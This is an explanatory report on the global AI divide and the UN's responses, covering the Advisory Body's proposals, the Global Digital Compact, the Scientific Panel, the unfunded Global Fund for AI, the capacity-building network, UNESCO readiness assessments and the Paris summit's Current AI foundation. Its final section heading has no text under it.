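# International capacity-building and UN responses to the global AI divide

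## What is the AI divide, and what has the UN agreed to do about it?

The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to use, adapt, build and govern artificial intelligence (AI). It became a subject of international negotiation around 2024. That year, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General proposed a worldwide fund and a network of centres to narrow the gap, and the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation with a part on AI. Most proposals since then are called AI capacity-building, which means help that leaves a country with lasting skills, computing, data, models and institutions, so giving a ministry free access to a chatbot would not count.

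People usually describe the AI divide as one between the Global North and the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific). In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that countries without their own AI capacity may end up as "merely consumers of, or resource providers for" technologies that others design, and miss the economic development that comes with making them. He added that AI designed from few perspectives can absorb existing biases and inequalities.

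### Online, using, adapting, building, governing

The AI divide consists of gaps in at least five separate abilities, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another.

Internet access is the first requirement, since nearly every AI service reaches people online. Some 24% of humanity, around two billion people, did not use the internet in 2026, according to a November 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a UN body of 40 experts. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reported the figure, which matches the estimate of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. ITU (2026) also found that the offline share had fallen from 26% a year earlier. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Connections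 in poor countries also tend to be slower and more expensive. 5G networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the level that counts as affordable.

According to the Scientific Panel's brief, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request, between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. These figures very probably come from Microsoft, since both appear in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the company's report for that quarter.

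Microsoft describes this gap as widening, which is true in percentage points but barely true as a ratio. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 24.7% of people in the North and 14.1% in the South used AI tools in the second half of 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave 27.5% and 15.4%. The gap grew from 10.6 percentage points in late 2025 to 12.6 by mid-2026. Over the same period, people in the North went from being about 1.75 times as likely to use the tools to about 1.78 times as likely. Use is growing at a similar rate in both regions, but the North started from a higher share, so the difference in percentage points increases.

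The measure is rough. Microsoft scales up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's working-age population, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure counts anyone who used a product during the period, so someone who asked a single question counts the same as someone who uses AI for work every day. The latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), so it leaves out some of the UN's 193 member states.

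The country rankings also don't fit the North–South picture well. The United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (64.3%) lead the world in AI use, and both belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranks 21st at 33.0%. Wealth and connectivity seem to explain use better than political grouping does, and heavy use is little evidence that a country can build AI of its own.

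Adapting AI means fitting an existing model to a local language, crop or health service. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, make this far cheaper than building a model from scratch. There is no agreed worldwide measure of the ability to adapt AI, and the closest substitute is evidence about language. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the Scientific Panel's brief on the UN Innovation Network's website, mentions substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little digital text, people can also get around a model's safety protections more easily. Someone counted as a user in Microsoft's statistics may therefore get a worse and less safe tool than a user who writes in English.

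The divide is widest in building AI. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), a Next Web article on the Scientific Panel's July 2026 report. By this measure, nearly every country, including most of Europe, is on the wrong side of the divide.

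The ability to govern AI is harder to measure. The usual proxy is whether a country has a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of United Nations member states and 84% of the least developed countries had none, according to a UN analysis of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. These figures are two years old, so more governments may have written one since. The proxy probably also overstates how prepared the other countries were, because many of them had yet to produce a clear plan for carrying out their strategy.

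The least-prepared countries tend to lack several of these abilities at once. Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. A tier 0 country typically has unreliable power and connectivity, hardly any structured data, few experts inside or outside government, and little private investment. At tier 1, a government has usually adopted a strategy, put some basic computing into a university or public institution, and begun trying out applications in fields such as health or farming. UN officials call the step from tier 0 to tier 1 the minimum irreducible AI capacity, and it is the main target of the proposed fund. Private investors have little reason to pay for this step because the returns are low and the risks high. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations statement on the Scientific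 Panel's first report that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." If he is right, the market will not close the gap by itself.

### The Advisory Body's diagnosis

Most of the UN's current plans originated with an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres convened it for twelve months from 26 October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members came from government, companies, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not bind any government. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found three gaps in how the world governs AI.

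The representation gap is about who takes part. The members examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention. They found that 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's membership, were party to none of them. Those 118 included 48 of 54 African states and 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the Western European group.

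The seven countries that were party to all seven initiatives are exactly the members of the G7. Since the sample includes a statement by G7 ministers, hardly any other country could have been party to all seven, so this half of the finding is weaker than it looks. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on some of the Advisory Body's choices. The Advisory Body did not count participation only through the European Union or the African Union, and it left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics because that came from within the UN.

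The Advisory Body's members used the term "coordination gap" to mean that separate initiatives could develop into incompatible sets of rules. They saw the same problem inside the UN, where many agencies deal with some aspect of AI and none deals with all of it. The implementation gap is the difference between what governments sign and what happens afterwards, and the Advisory Body placed capacity-building under this heading. A government that endorses principles on trustworthy AI can do little with them if it has nobody able to test a system.

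The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: an independent international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a capacity development network, a global fund for AI, a common framework for AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not propose an international agency with powers to monitor or enforce, though its members thought that might change if the risks became more serious.

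The Advisory Body observed that none of the top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. (It called this a proxy, because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.) It did not conclude that every country should have such a cluster. It wrote that it would be "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that even rich countries and companies struggle to get, and that the answer "may not always be more compute". Its stated aim was fairly modest, to "put a floor under the AI divide" so that no country falls below some basic level. A floor would leave the concentration at the top as it is, and the Advisory Body did not make catching up with the leaders a test of the UN's efforts.

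### What member states agreed

Governments had already begun to take positions in the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The United States led resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, and China led resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The Assembly adopted the first on 21 March 2024 and the second on 1 July 2024, according to a list of texts from Fudan University. The American text emphasizes the qualities an AI system should have, while the Chinese text emphasizes what developing countries lack. Neither created an institution or a budget. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI saw the resolutions as a sign that the leading AI nations accepted the need to include countries outside existing initiatives.

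The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024 as an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. It is a non-binding recommendation to states. No parliament ratified it, no court can enforce it, and a government can legally spend nothing on capacity-building abroad. The Assembly can, however, give instructions to the UN Secretariat, and officials do act on them. As a result, the parts of the Compact that involve reports or meetings have moved much faster than the parts that depend on funding.

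Member states took up two of the Advisory Body's recommendations, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, largely unchanged. According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, member states included both in the Compact and then set them up through a resolution.

The Advisory Body had recommended creating a fund, but states only asked the Secretary-General to "develop innovative voluntary financing options", taking that proposal into account, and to bring these to the Assembly for consideration. In the same passage, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page reproduces, states called for more spending on AI capacity-building, especially by companies and philanthropists. No state promised a contribution in the passage. The UN's tracking page now marks the item "Completed", which refers to the delivery of Guterres's report in July 2025.

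Governments treated the capacity network similarly. In the Compact, they spoke of partnerships and of using existing UN mechanisms but did not found the network that the Advisory Body had described. One did not appear until July 2026. They called on standards bodies to work together but did not set up an exchange. They gave data governance to a working group under an existing UN commission, with a remit much wider than AI training data. They also asked for an office covering digital technology in general, now called the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, instead of one dedicated to AI.

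### Resolution 79/325 and the Scientific Panel

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly acted on the two surviving recommendations by adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI policy. Neither has any regulatory power, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

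The dialogue and the Panel are both somewhat smaller than the Advisory Body wanted. It had asked for a dialogue twice a year, but the first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and the second is due in New York in May 2027. It had also asked for quarterly digests from the Panel on uses of AI for development. Instead, the Panel must produce an annual report and may add thematic briefs when its members see a need. The Panel's remit excludes military AI.

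The Panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, with at most two of any nationality, and 19 are women. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Guterres proposed the final list, and the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, this time by vote rather than consensus. They serve for three years in a personal capacity (Danish, 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*) and must disclose financial and professional interests. In March they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. UN staff support the work, but the UN does not review or approve the findings.

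The Panel is mainly useful to countries with less AI capacity as a shared source of evidence. A government with no AI institute gets the same assessment, on the same day, as one with several. The Panel's members may not prescribe policy and have no money to distribute. They published their first report on 1 July 2026 and devoted their second thematic brief, in November, to capacity-building. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the brief described three routes for countries: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building their own.

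## How would a global AI fund and a network of centres work, and do they exist?

The capacity network exists, but so far the fund does not. Centres from roughly 20 countries launched the network in Geneva in July 2026 and are still working out how it will operate. Guterres has asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI, but no government, company or foundation appears to have promised any of it. The Advisory Body had designed the two together, with the fund paying for part of what the centres would offer.

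### Recommendations 4 and 5

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the network as its recommendation 4. It would link UN-affiliated centres willing to share expertise, compute and training data. A research team in a country with few chips could apply for time on another centre's machines and use it to train an existing model further on local data (fine-tuning). Officials would learn how to govern AI, entrepreneurs could test products in a controlled environment (a sandbox), and promising people would receive fellowships at universities or companies.

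The fund, recommendation 5, would collect money and gifts in kind from public and private sources and distribute them partly through the network. The Advisory Body wanted it to pay for shared computing, testing tools, data sets, and a repository of models for development projects. Its members also hoped the fund would give countries with different regulations a reason to agree on common templates for handling data and models.

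Most items on the Advisory Body's list are shared facilities that developers in many countries could use. In the United Nations financing report of July 2025, which the Compact had requested, Guterres proposed a fund that would instead mainly build capacity in individual countries, starting with the least prepared. He also separated two cheaper measures from the fund, a platform where funders coordinate and a mechanism for matching donated services with countries that want them. Both could go ahead even if the fund stayed small.

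### Who pays at each tier

Guterres's five tiers of AI maturity also serve as a guide to financing, because the funding sources open to a country change as it moves up.

| Tier | Typical situation | Realistic sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, AI nascent | Unreliable power and connectivity, few experts, little usable data | Domestic revenue, philanthropy, aid |
| 1, AI experimenters | Basic computing in a university or ministry, first pilots | Domestic revenue, philanthropy, aid |
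| 2, AI ready | National data centre or mid-sized cluster, start-ups emerging | Development-bank loans, some patient private capital |
| 3, AI-enabled | AI in wide use, stable energy, skilled workforce | Blends of grants, development loans and private investment |
| 4, AI developers | Able to train large models | Private equity and debt |

Private investors and commercial lenders mostly stay away from tiers 0 and 1, because a data centre built where the power fails and few customers can pay will probably earn less than one built elsewhere. Grants therefore matter most in these tiers, and the fund's purpose is to support a country until it can attract other financing.

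The grants would pay for the minimum irreducible AI capacity, which has six parts: skills, compute, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration. In practice, this is fairly modest. A country would have a small amount of local computing, backed by cloud services, and would reuse models that others had trained. A national AI centre would manage the shared equipment, run training and take part in negotiations on standards. The government could then test applications itself and write rules with some understanding of the technology.

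Guterres expected the package to be about the same size in every country in the early stages, regardless of population. This is plausible for a national centre but much less so for training. The 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable (the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states) include Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, and Ethiopia, with well over a hundred million.

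Guterres proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Split equally among all 92 vulnerable states, that would give each about $11 million to $33 million. Each would get about $3 million a year if the smaller sum were spread over four years, or $16 million a year if the larger were spread over two. Some of the 92 are probably past tier 0 already, and a fund that began with half of them could give each twice as much. Guterres's report doesn't estimate what the minimum costs in one country, so it's hard to say whether $11 million would be enough.

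### How the fund would make grants

Donors would pay into a single pool managed by an administrative agent. A government would submit a proposal with goals, activities and a budget, and an independent technical panel would assess it. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, recipients' representatives and other stakeholders would guide decisions. Smaller donors and civil society groups would advise through a separate body, partly to keep commercial interests from dominating. The fund would have benchmarks and a plan for closing once it had met them.

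The main model for the AI fund is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A national committee designs the programme, outside experts review it, and later payments depend on whether the country reaches targets set in advance. An inspector general investigates misuse. The full AI fund would be $3 billion, about what the health fund has disbursed in an average year.

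Payment by results is harder to apply to AI than to disease. A health programme can count the patients it treats. For debt relief, Guterres gives examples of AI milestones such as a minimum of computing infrastructure, a set number of trained professionals and a completed national strategy. A government could meet all three and still be unable to run a useful system. The Scientific Panel similarly warned in its November 2026 brief that compute, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", in UNIN's summary. Payment by results also holds money back until a country performs, while the least-prepared countries need predictable money before they can perform. Guterres leaves room for both ordinary grants, for predictability, and performance-based ones, for accountability.

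His transparency rules also leave a gap. Contributions and decisions would be public, and an annual report would describe results, but financial reporting would cover only overall spending. An outsider might therefore know that a country had received a grant but have trouble finding out how it spent the money.

### Where the money could come from

Governments and foundations would supply the fund's core financing. The member states had asked for "innovative" options, so Guterres added several, most of which have a precedent in global health.

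The most novel option is for a consortium of large technology platforms to voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, which only a very broad consortium could reach, or $2 trillion at the higher rate. Guterres also suggested smaller voluntary payments from cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchain services.

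His precedent is the airline-ticket charge behind Unitaid, a global health agency, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, an AI fund would need roughly 8 years to collect $1 billion and 23 years to collect $3 billion, but the plan runs for only two to four years. The AI fund would probably raise money more slowly, because governments such as France require airlines to collect the ticket charge, while the technology contribution would be a donation that a company could stop paying whenever its profits fell.

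Bonds would let a global AI fund spend donors' pledges before the donors pay them. The precedent is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank, acting as treasurer, sells bonds against those pledges. Gavi receives the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

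The bonds make donors' money available sooner, but donors still have to provide it, with interest. They may also be poorly suited to large data centres, one of the uses Guterres had in mind. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a donor might still be paying for equipment that its owner had scrapped. Training teachers and collecting language data look like better uses for long-term borrowing.

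In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country invests an equivalent amount in AI. Guterres described this as immediate fiscal relief, which is only partly right. If the government has to spend the full amount on AI, it has no more money for other things than before, although the money is invested in the country instead of going to the creditor. A government that was never going to repay the debt would have to find new money.

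Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants, so that the same donations would support more spending. However, these loans become easier to arrange as a country moves up the tiers, and the fund is mainly for countries at the bottom. Guterres acknowledged that schemes using grants to attract private investors to local AI companies have a similar limit, because they will probably work only after a country has the minimum capacity.

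Companies could also give services through a matching mechanism that Guterres proposed, offering computing credits or training at cost or below the market price in return for access to new markets and talent. These services are probably the easiest contribution to obtain, since spare cloud capacity costs a provider little. But the credits could leave a ministry dependent on one supplier once they run out. Guterres's proposal would limit that risk by providing help only when a country requests it and in line with that country's strategy.

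### What has happened to the fund

In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. He also said the General Assembly had encouraged his call, though the Assembly had only asked him for options.

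There has been little visible progress since. In July 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, was still asking for the "establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). As of early December 2026, there has been no prominent announcement of a host institution, a founding decision or a first contribution. An undisclosed commitment could exist, but the UN would have good reason to publicise one.

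The UN already has a fund for digital work, but it has raised far less than $3 billion. The UN launched the Digital Cooperation Fund in 2023, and donors had committed a total of $8.6 million by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That total is less than the lowest estimate above for one country's share of the AI fund. The money covers digital public infrastructure and open-source software as well as AI governance, and the donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation.

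### The network that did start

The network grew out of cooperation between Kenya, the Saudi data and AI authority and a UNESCO-sponsored AI ethics centre in Riyadh, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. India hosted the first in-person preparatory meeting in November 2025. At a second meeting in Dakar in January 2026, about six centres adopted a cooperation framework, according to Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese former member of the Advisory Body, in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), a record of a session at the New Delhi summit. By then 14 countries had nominated institutions.

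The formal launch took place on 5 July 2026, the day before the first Global Dialogue. Zong (2026), in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, counted 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations. The institutions that signed the framework at the ceremony came from four African countries (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Senegal), six Asian countries (Cambodia, China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Viet Nam), Brazil and Germany. A representative of the African Union also signed. Four countries on the February list (Rwanda, Slovakia, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago) were not among those signatories, though they may have signed separately or may still sign.

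Governments nominate the members, which are mostly universities and research institutes. India's member is the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and China's is a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Germany's foreign ministry chose the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. HIIG (2026) put the membership at more than 20 countries, slightly above Zong's figure.

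Members of the network share resources through an "offer sheet". Each centre lists what it can provide, such as a course, a data set, a model or computing time, and other members look for what they lack. Joseph Wafula, who directs an AI centre at a Kenyan university, said members had begun using the list in places such as Kenya, according to *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), an account by the network's Chinese member, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. He did not say how much computing or data was involved. The network's plans include a joint curriculum, wider access to open computing and data, and academic exchanges, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Members also want a blueprint for countries that have no centre yet, and have asked the UN's digital office to write the first draft.

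These are early steps, and most of the accounts come from members with an interest in the network's success. HIIG describes the current phase as "early, constitutive", with members still building structures and governance processes. At the New Delhi session, the director of the Riyadh centre described a course that 6,000 women from 86 countries had completed. The course is a Saudi programme that other members might now use, so the number of graduates does not measure the network's own work.

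The offer sheet works only if enough centres have resources to share. A Cambodian researcher at the Chinese centre's July forum called the shortage of infrastructure a bottleneck, and also mentioned cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of producing good local material quickly. Matching centres can't fix a shortage that most of them share. The Advisory Body had expected the fund to supply money for this, but neither Zong nor HIIG mentions a common budget. For now, a centre that offers computing time presumably pays for it itself, and the best-resourced members will have the most influence over what the network provides. The Chinese centre has already led planning for the interim secretariat and the drafting of operating rules.

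### Larger sums by other routes

Much larger figures have appeared for funding outside the UN fund, but they refer to money at different stages. A target is what someone hopes to raise, a pledge is what a donor promises to give, and a disbursement is what a recipient has received.

In early 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to establish a $60 billion fund, twenty times Guterres's target. Such a resolution sets a target but does not oblige anyone to contribute. In a report published a few months later, Guterres warned that many aspects of the recent announcements were preliminary and several had no clear source of funding. Even if the African fund were fully funded and covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still receive nothing.

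The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have an AI 10 Billion Initiative, and the amount in its name is also a target. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026, which is a firmer commitment because the foundation has its own endowment. That pledge matches the low end of Guterres's range. It is still a promise of future grants, and how much capacity it builds will depend on what those grants buy. A foundation can spend heavily on AI tools for clinics or farms without leaving behind a local team able to maintain them.

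Although none of these three figures is money already paid out, they suggest that donors interested in AI for poorer countries prefer channels that they control or that serve their own region, which is a problem for a pooled global fund.

### Donor cuts, the UN's finances and duplication

Several large donors have cut foreign aid since 2025, so a new fund would compete with vaccines and food for a shrinking budget. Guterres replies that cutting AI investment now would be short-sighted, because the technology will shape economies for decades and newly connected regions will become markets for the companies that build it. The sum is small for the industry, since Gill said in July 2026 that worldwide AI-related investment was approaching $1 trillion for the year, and $3 billion is 0.3% of that. But a company that donates bears the whole cost of its donation, while its competitors can sell to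 the same new customers without contributing. A consortium could spread the cost, though the same incentive to let others pay may prevent one from forming. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser warned in September against a drift "toward global governance", so political support from Washington looks unlikely too.

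The UN is short of cash, largely because some member states pay their dues late or not at all. Guterres's design partly addresses this because voluntary contributions would be held in a separate pool, which a development bank could help run. But the UN would still need staff to support the work, and it already seeks donations for much smaller tasks. For example, the Digital Cooperation Fund is raising money to support the Scientific Panel and to pay for delegates from developing countries to attend the Global Dialogue.

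The objection with the most evidence is duplication of existing work. The UN Development Programme assesses countries' readiness for AI, the ITU runs a coalition for AI skills with about 50 partners, and UNESCO trains civil servants. The United Nations University's *Global AI Network* (2026) had 131 members in 37 countries, 71% of them from the Global South. It also forms partnerships for AI training, and it covers more countries than the capacity network.

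Guterres's report repeats the Advisory Body's September 2024 judgement that no existing fund had both the scale and the mandate for the job. The Advisory Body's members had noted that existing UN funds had limited AI expertise, struggled to attract private money, and didn't always pay governments directly. This is a fair case for a new source of grants but a weaker one for a new network, because existing bodies already provide training and exchange. The capacity network differs from them in that governments nominate its members, and those members offer computing and data as well as courses.

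His other answer to duplication was the coordination platform. Major donors would meet every quarter to share their upcoming commitments, use common measures of progress and look for projects to finance together. The platform would cost little and leave donors in control of their own money, and it could start before anyone contributes to the fund. The drawback is that a donor could still choose to fund a visible project of its own near another donor's.

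## What do UNESCO and the Paris summit's partners provide, and does such help work?

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, mostly helps governments find out what they lack for AI and trains judges and officials. The partners behind the Paris AI summit of February 2025 promised money for shared data and open tools. There is some good evidence that AI tools help people in poorer countries when a local organisation introduces them carefully. There is much weaker evidence that an assessment or a course makes a government more capable, partly because organisers tend to count participants and rarely check what they can do afterwards.

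### How a UNESCO readiness assessment works

UNESCO's mandate comes from its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted unanimously in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. In this non-binding document, UNESCO asks governments to protect human rights, keep people responsible for decisions that involve AI, and avoid using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

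Many governments had neither the laws nor the staff to do this, so member states asked, according to UNESCO, for a way to assess how ready they were at a given time. UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a whole country, in Prague on 13 December 2022. It also launched the Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines a single AI system.

UNESCO's staff, guided by outside experts, first turned the Recommendation's broad principles into indicators, according to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*. The indicators cover law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. An assessor might ask whether the country has a data protection law, how many women study computing, or how reliable its connectivity is. Assessors also judge whether existing laws are adequate and how much technical ability public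 servants have, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*.

UNESCO and the government divide the work, and a local contractor often does much of the research. In India, the contractor was the law firm Ikigai Law, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project, according to UNESCO (2026). The team consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. A country receives a published report with recommendations, but it isn't ranked or given money to carry them out.

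A government helps produce its own assessment, so it has some influence over how the results look. El Salvador's assessment was fairly flattering. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes strong legal structures and a leading regional position. UNESCO prepared the assessment with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which therefore existed before the exercise. Cambodia's assessment was more critical. The OECD entry *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) mentions fragmented institutions and no finalised national AI strategy, though the government was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws.

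It is also easier for an assessor to confirm that a law or an agency exists than to confirm that it does anything. Rich countries have this problem too. Boechat, citing the Scientific Panel's November 2026 brief, reports that 83% of members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

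### From diagnosis to a bill in Chile

Chile was the first country to finish the assessment and publish its report, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. Foresight, a Chilean consultancy that UNESCO hired, completed the work with the country's science ministry in under a year. In May 2024 the government issued an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations.

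UNESCO's assessment plausibly contributed to the Chilean government's bill, but it's hard to say how much. Chile had already adopted an AI policy in 2021, and members of its Congress proposed a separate AI bill in 2023. The European Union was also finishing its AI Act, and the government's bill has similar risk categories. A government this active would probably have revised its policy anyway, although the assessment may have shaped the content. A bill also creates little capacity until Congress passes it and somebody pays for an authority with staff who can inspect AI systems.

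Cambodia may be a better long-term test because it had no finished strategy to start from. If it adopts and funds one that follows the recommendations, there will be stronger reason to credit the assessment, at least partly.

### Counting countries and judges

When indicelatam.cl described Chile's experience, about 50 countries were working with the methodology, 14 of them in Latin America. Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba had not yet published their reports. The count therefore includes countries at every stage from a first agreement to a finished report, and it does not show whether a government acted on its report.

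The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has a separate assessment, and its count is more informative because it separates completed assessments from those in progress. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026, with 10 more under way. Adding these to UNESCO's total could double-count countries that go through both.

UNESCO's training for courts responds to a clear need. About 44% of the judges and other court professionals it surveyed already used AI tools, but only 9% had received training in them, according to *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, the law firm OlarteMoure's summary of UNESCO's guidelines for courts. A judge who doesn't know that chatbots can invent precedents might rely on a fake one in a ruling.

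The in-person courses are short and small. In Kigali, UNESCO, the German development agency GIZ and the justice ministry trained 31 legal professionals over two days, according to *AI, Data Protection and the Rule of Law* by Rwanda's Ministry of Justice. UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a three-day course in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 countries. With about two judges per country, the course could have a wide effect only if those judges taught their colleagues or wrote rules for their courts.

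Online teaching can reach far more people. UNESCO and the University of Oxford opened a free course in April 2026 that takes about 18 hours, according to CCJ Academy's *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (2026). UNESCO pays for it with European Union support, and French and Spanish versions were due in June. The course will probably enrol far more people than all the workshops combined. But enrolment is an even weaker measure than attendance, because many people don't finish the free online courses they start. Even a certificate shows only that someone completed the material. To find out whether the training worked, UNESCO would need to test judges before and after it, or check whether their courts later handled AI-generated evidence better than similar courts did.

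### The Paris statement and Current AI

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, Brazil, the European Union and the African Union Commission, endorsed its closing statement. Their first listed priority was "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". They also announced an initiative on public-interest AI, meaning models, data and tools built and shared as public goods rather than mainly for profit. The statement was non-binding and set no national contributions.

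The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's statement. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Neither objection was about digital divides, so the refusals are weak evidence that either government opposed helping poorer countries with AI.

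The main source of money to come out of the Paris summit was Current AI, a foundation that launched with $400 million in commitments and a goal of raising $2.5 billion over five years. Its founder, Martin Tisné, led a philanthropic programme called the AI Collaborative. Its backers included the French government, the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Salesforce, and other supporting governments included Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The foundation planned to widen access to good data sets, pay for open-source tools and infrastructure, and develop ways to hold AI developers accountable, for example by measuring the social and environmental effects of their systems.

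The opening commitments were 16% of the target, but more than forty times what donors had committed to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund by March 2026. This difference is another sign that donors prefer channels they control. The foundation could take years to turn the commitments into grants and finished tools.

Guterres wants the proposed Global Fund for AI to build up individual countries, while Current AI would mostly pay for things that anyone can use. A good collection of recorded Hausa speech, for example, could serve developers in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana without any of their governments applying for a grant. But somebody in each country still has to turn the recordings into a working service, and a ministry with no engineers would gain little from open tools alone. The two approaches would therefore work better together than separately.

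A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom did endorse the declaration of the next summit, the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration pointed to a charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely and a shared collection of successful AI applications for other countries to copy. Both are voluntary, so the charter does not require owners of chips to lend them.

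India's domestic programme is a more concrete example of shared access. The government subsidises tens of thousands of AI chips run by private companies, and start-ups and researchers can rent them for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Copying the programme would require a sizeable budget and capable data-centre companies, so it suits countries that already have some infrastructure better than those at tier 0.

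### Three routes to AI capacity

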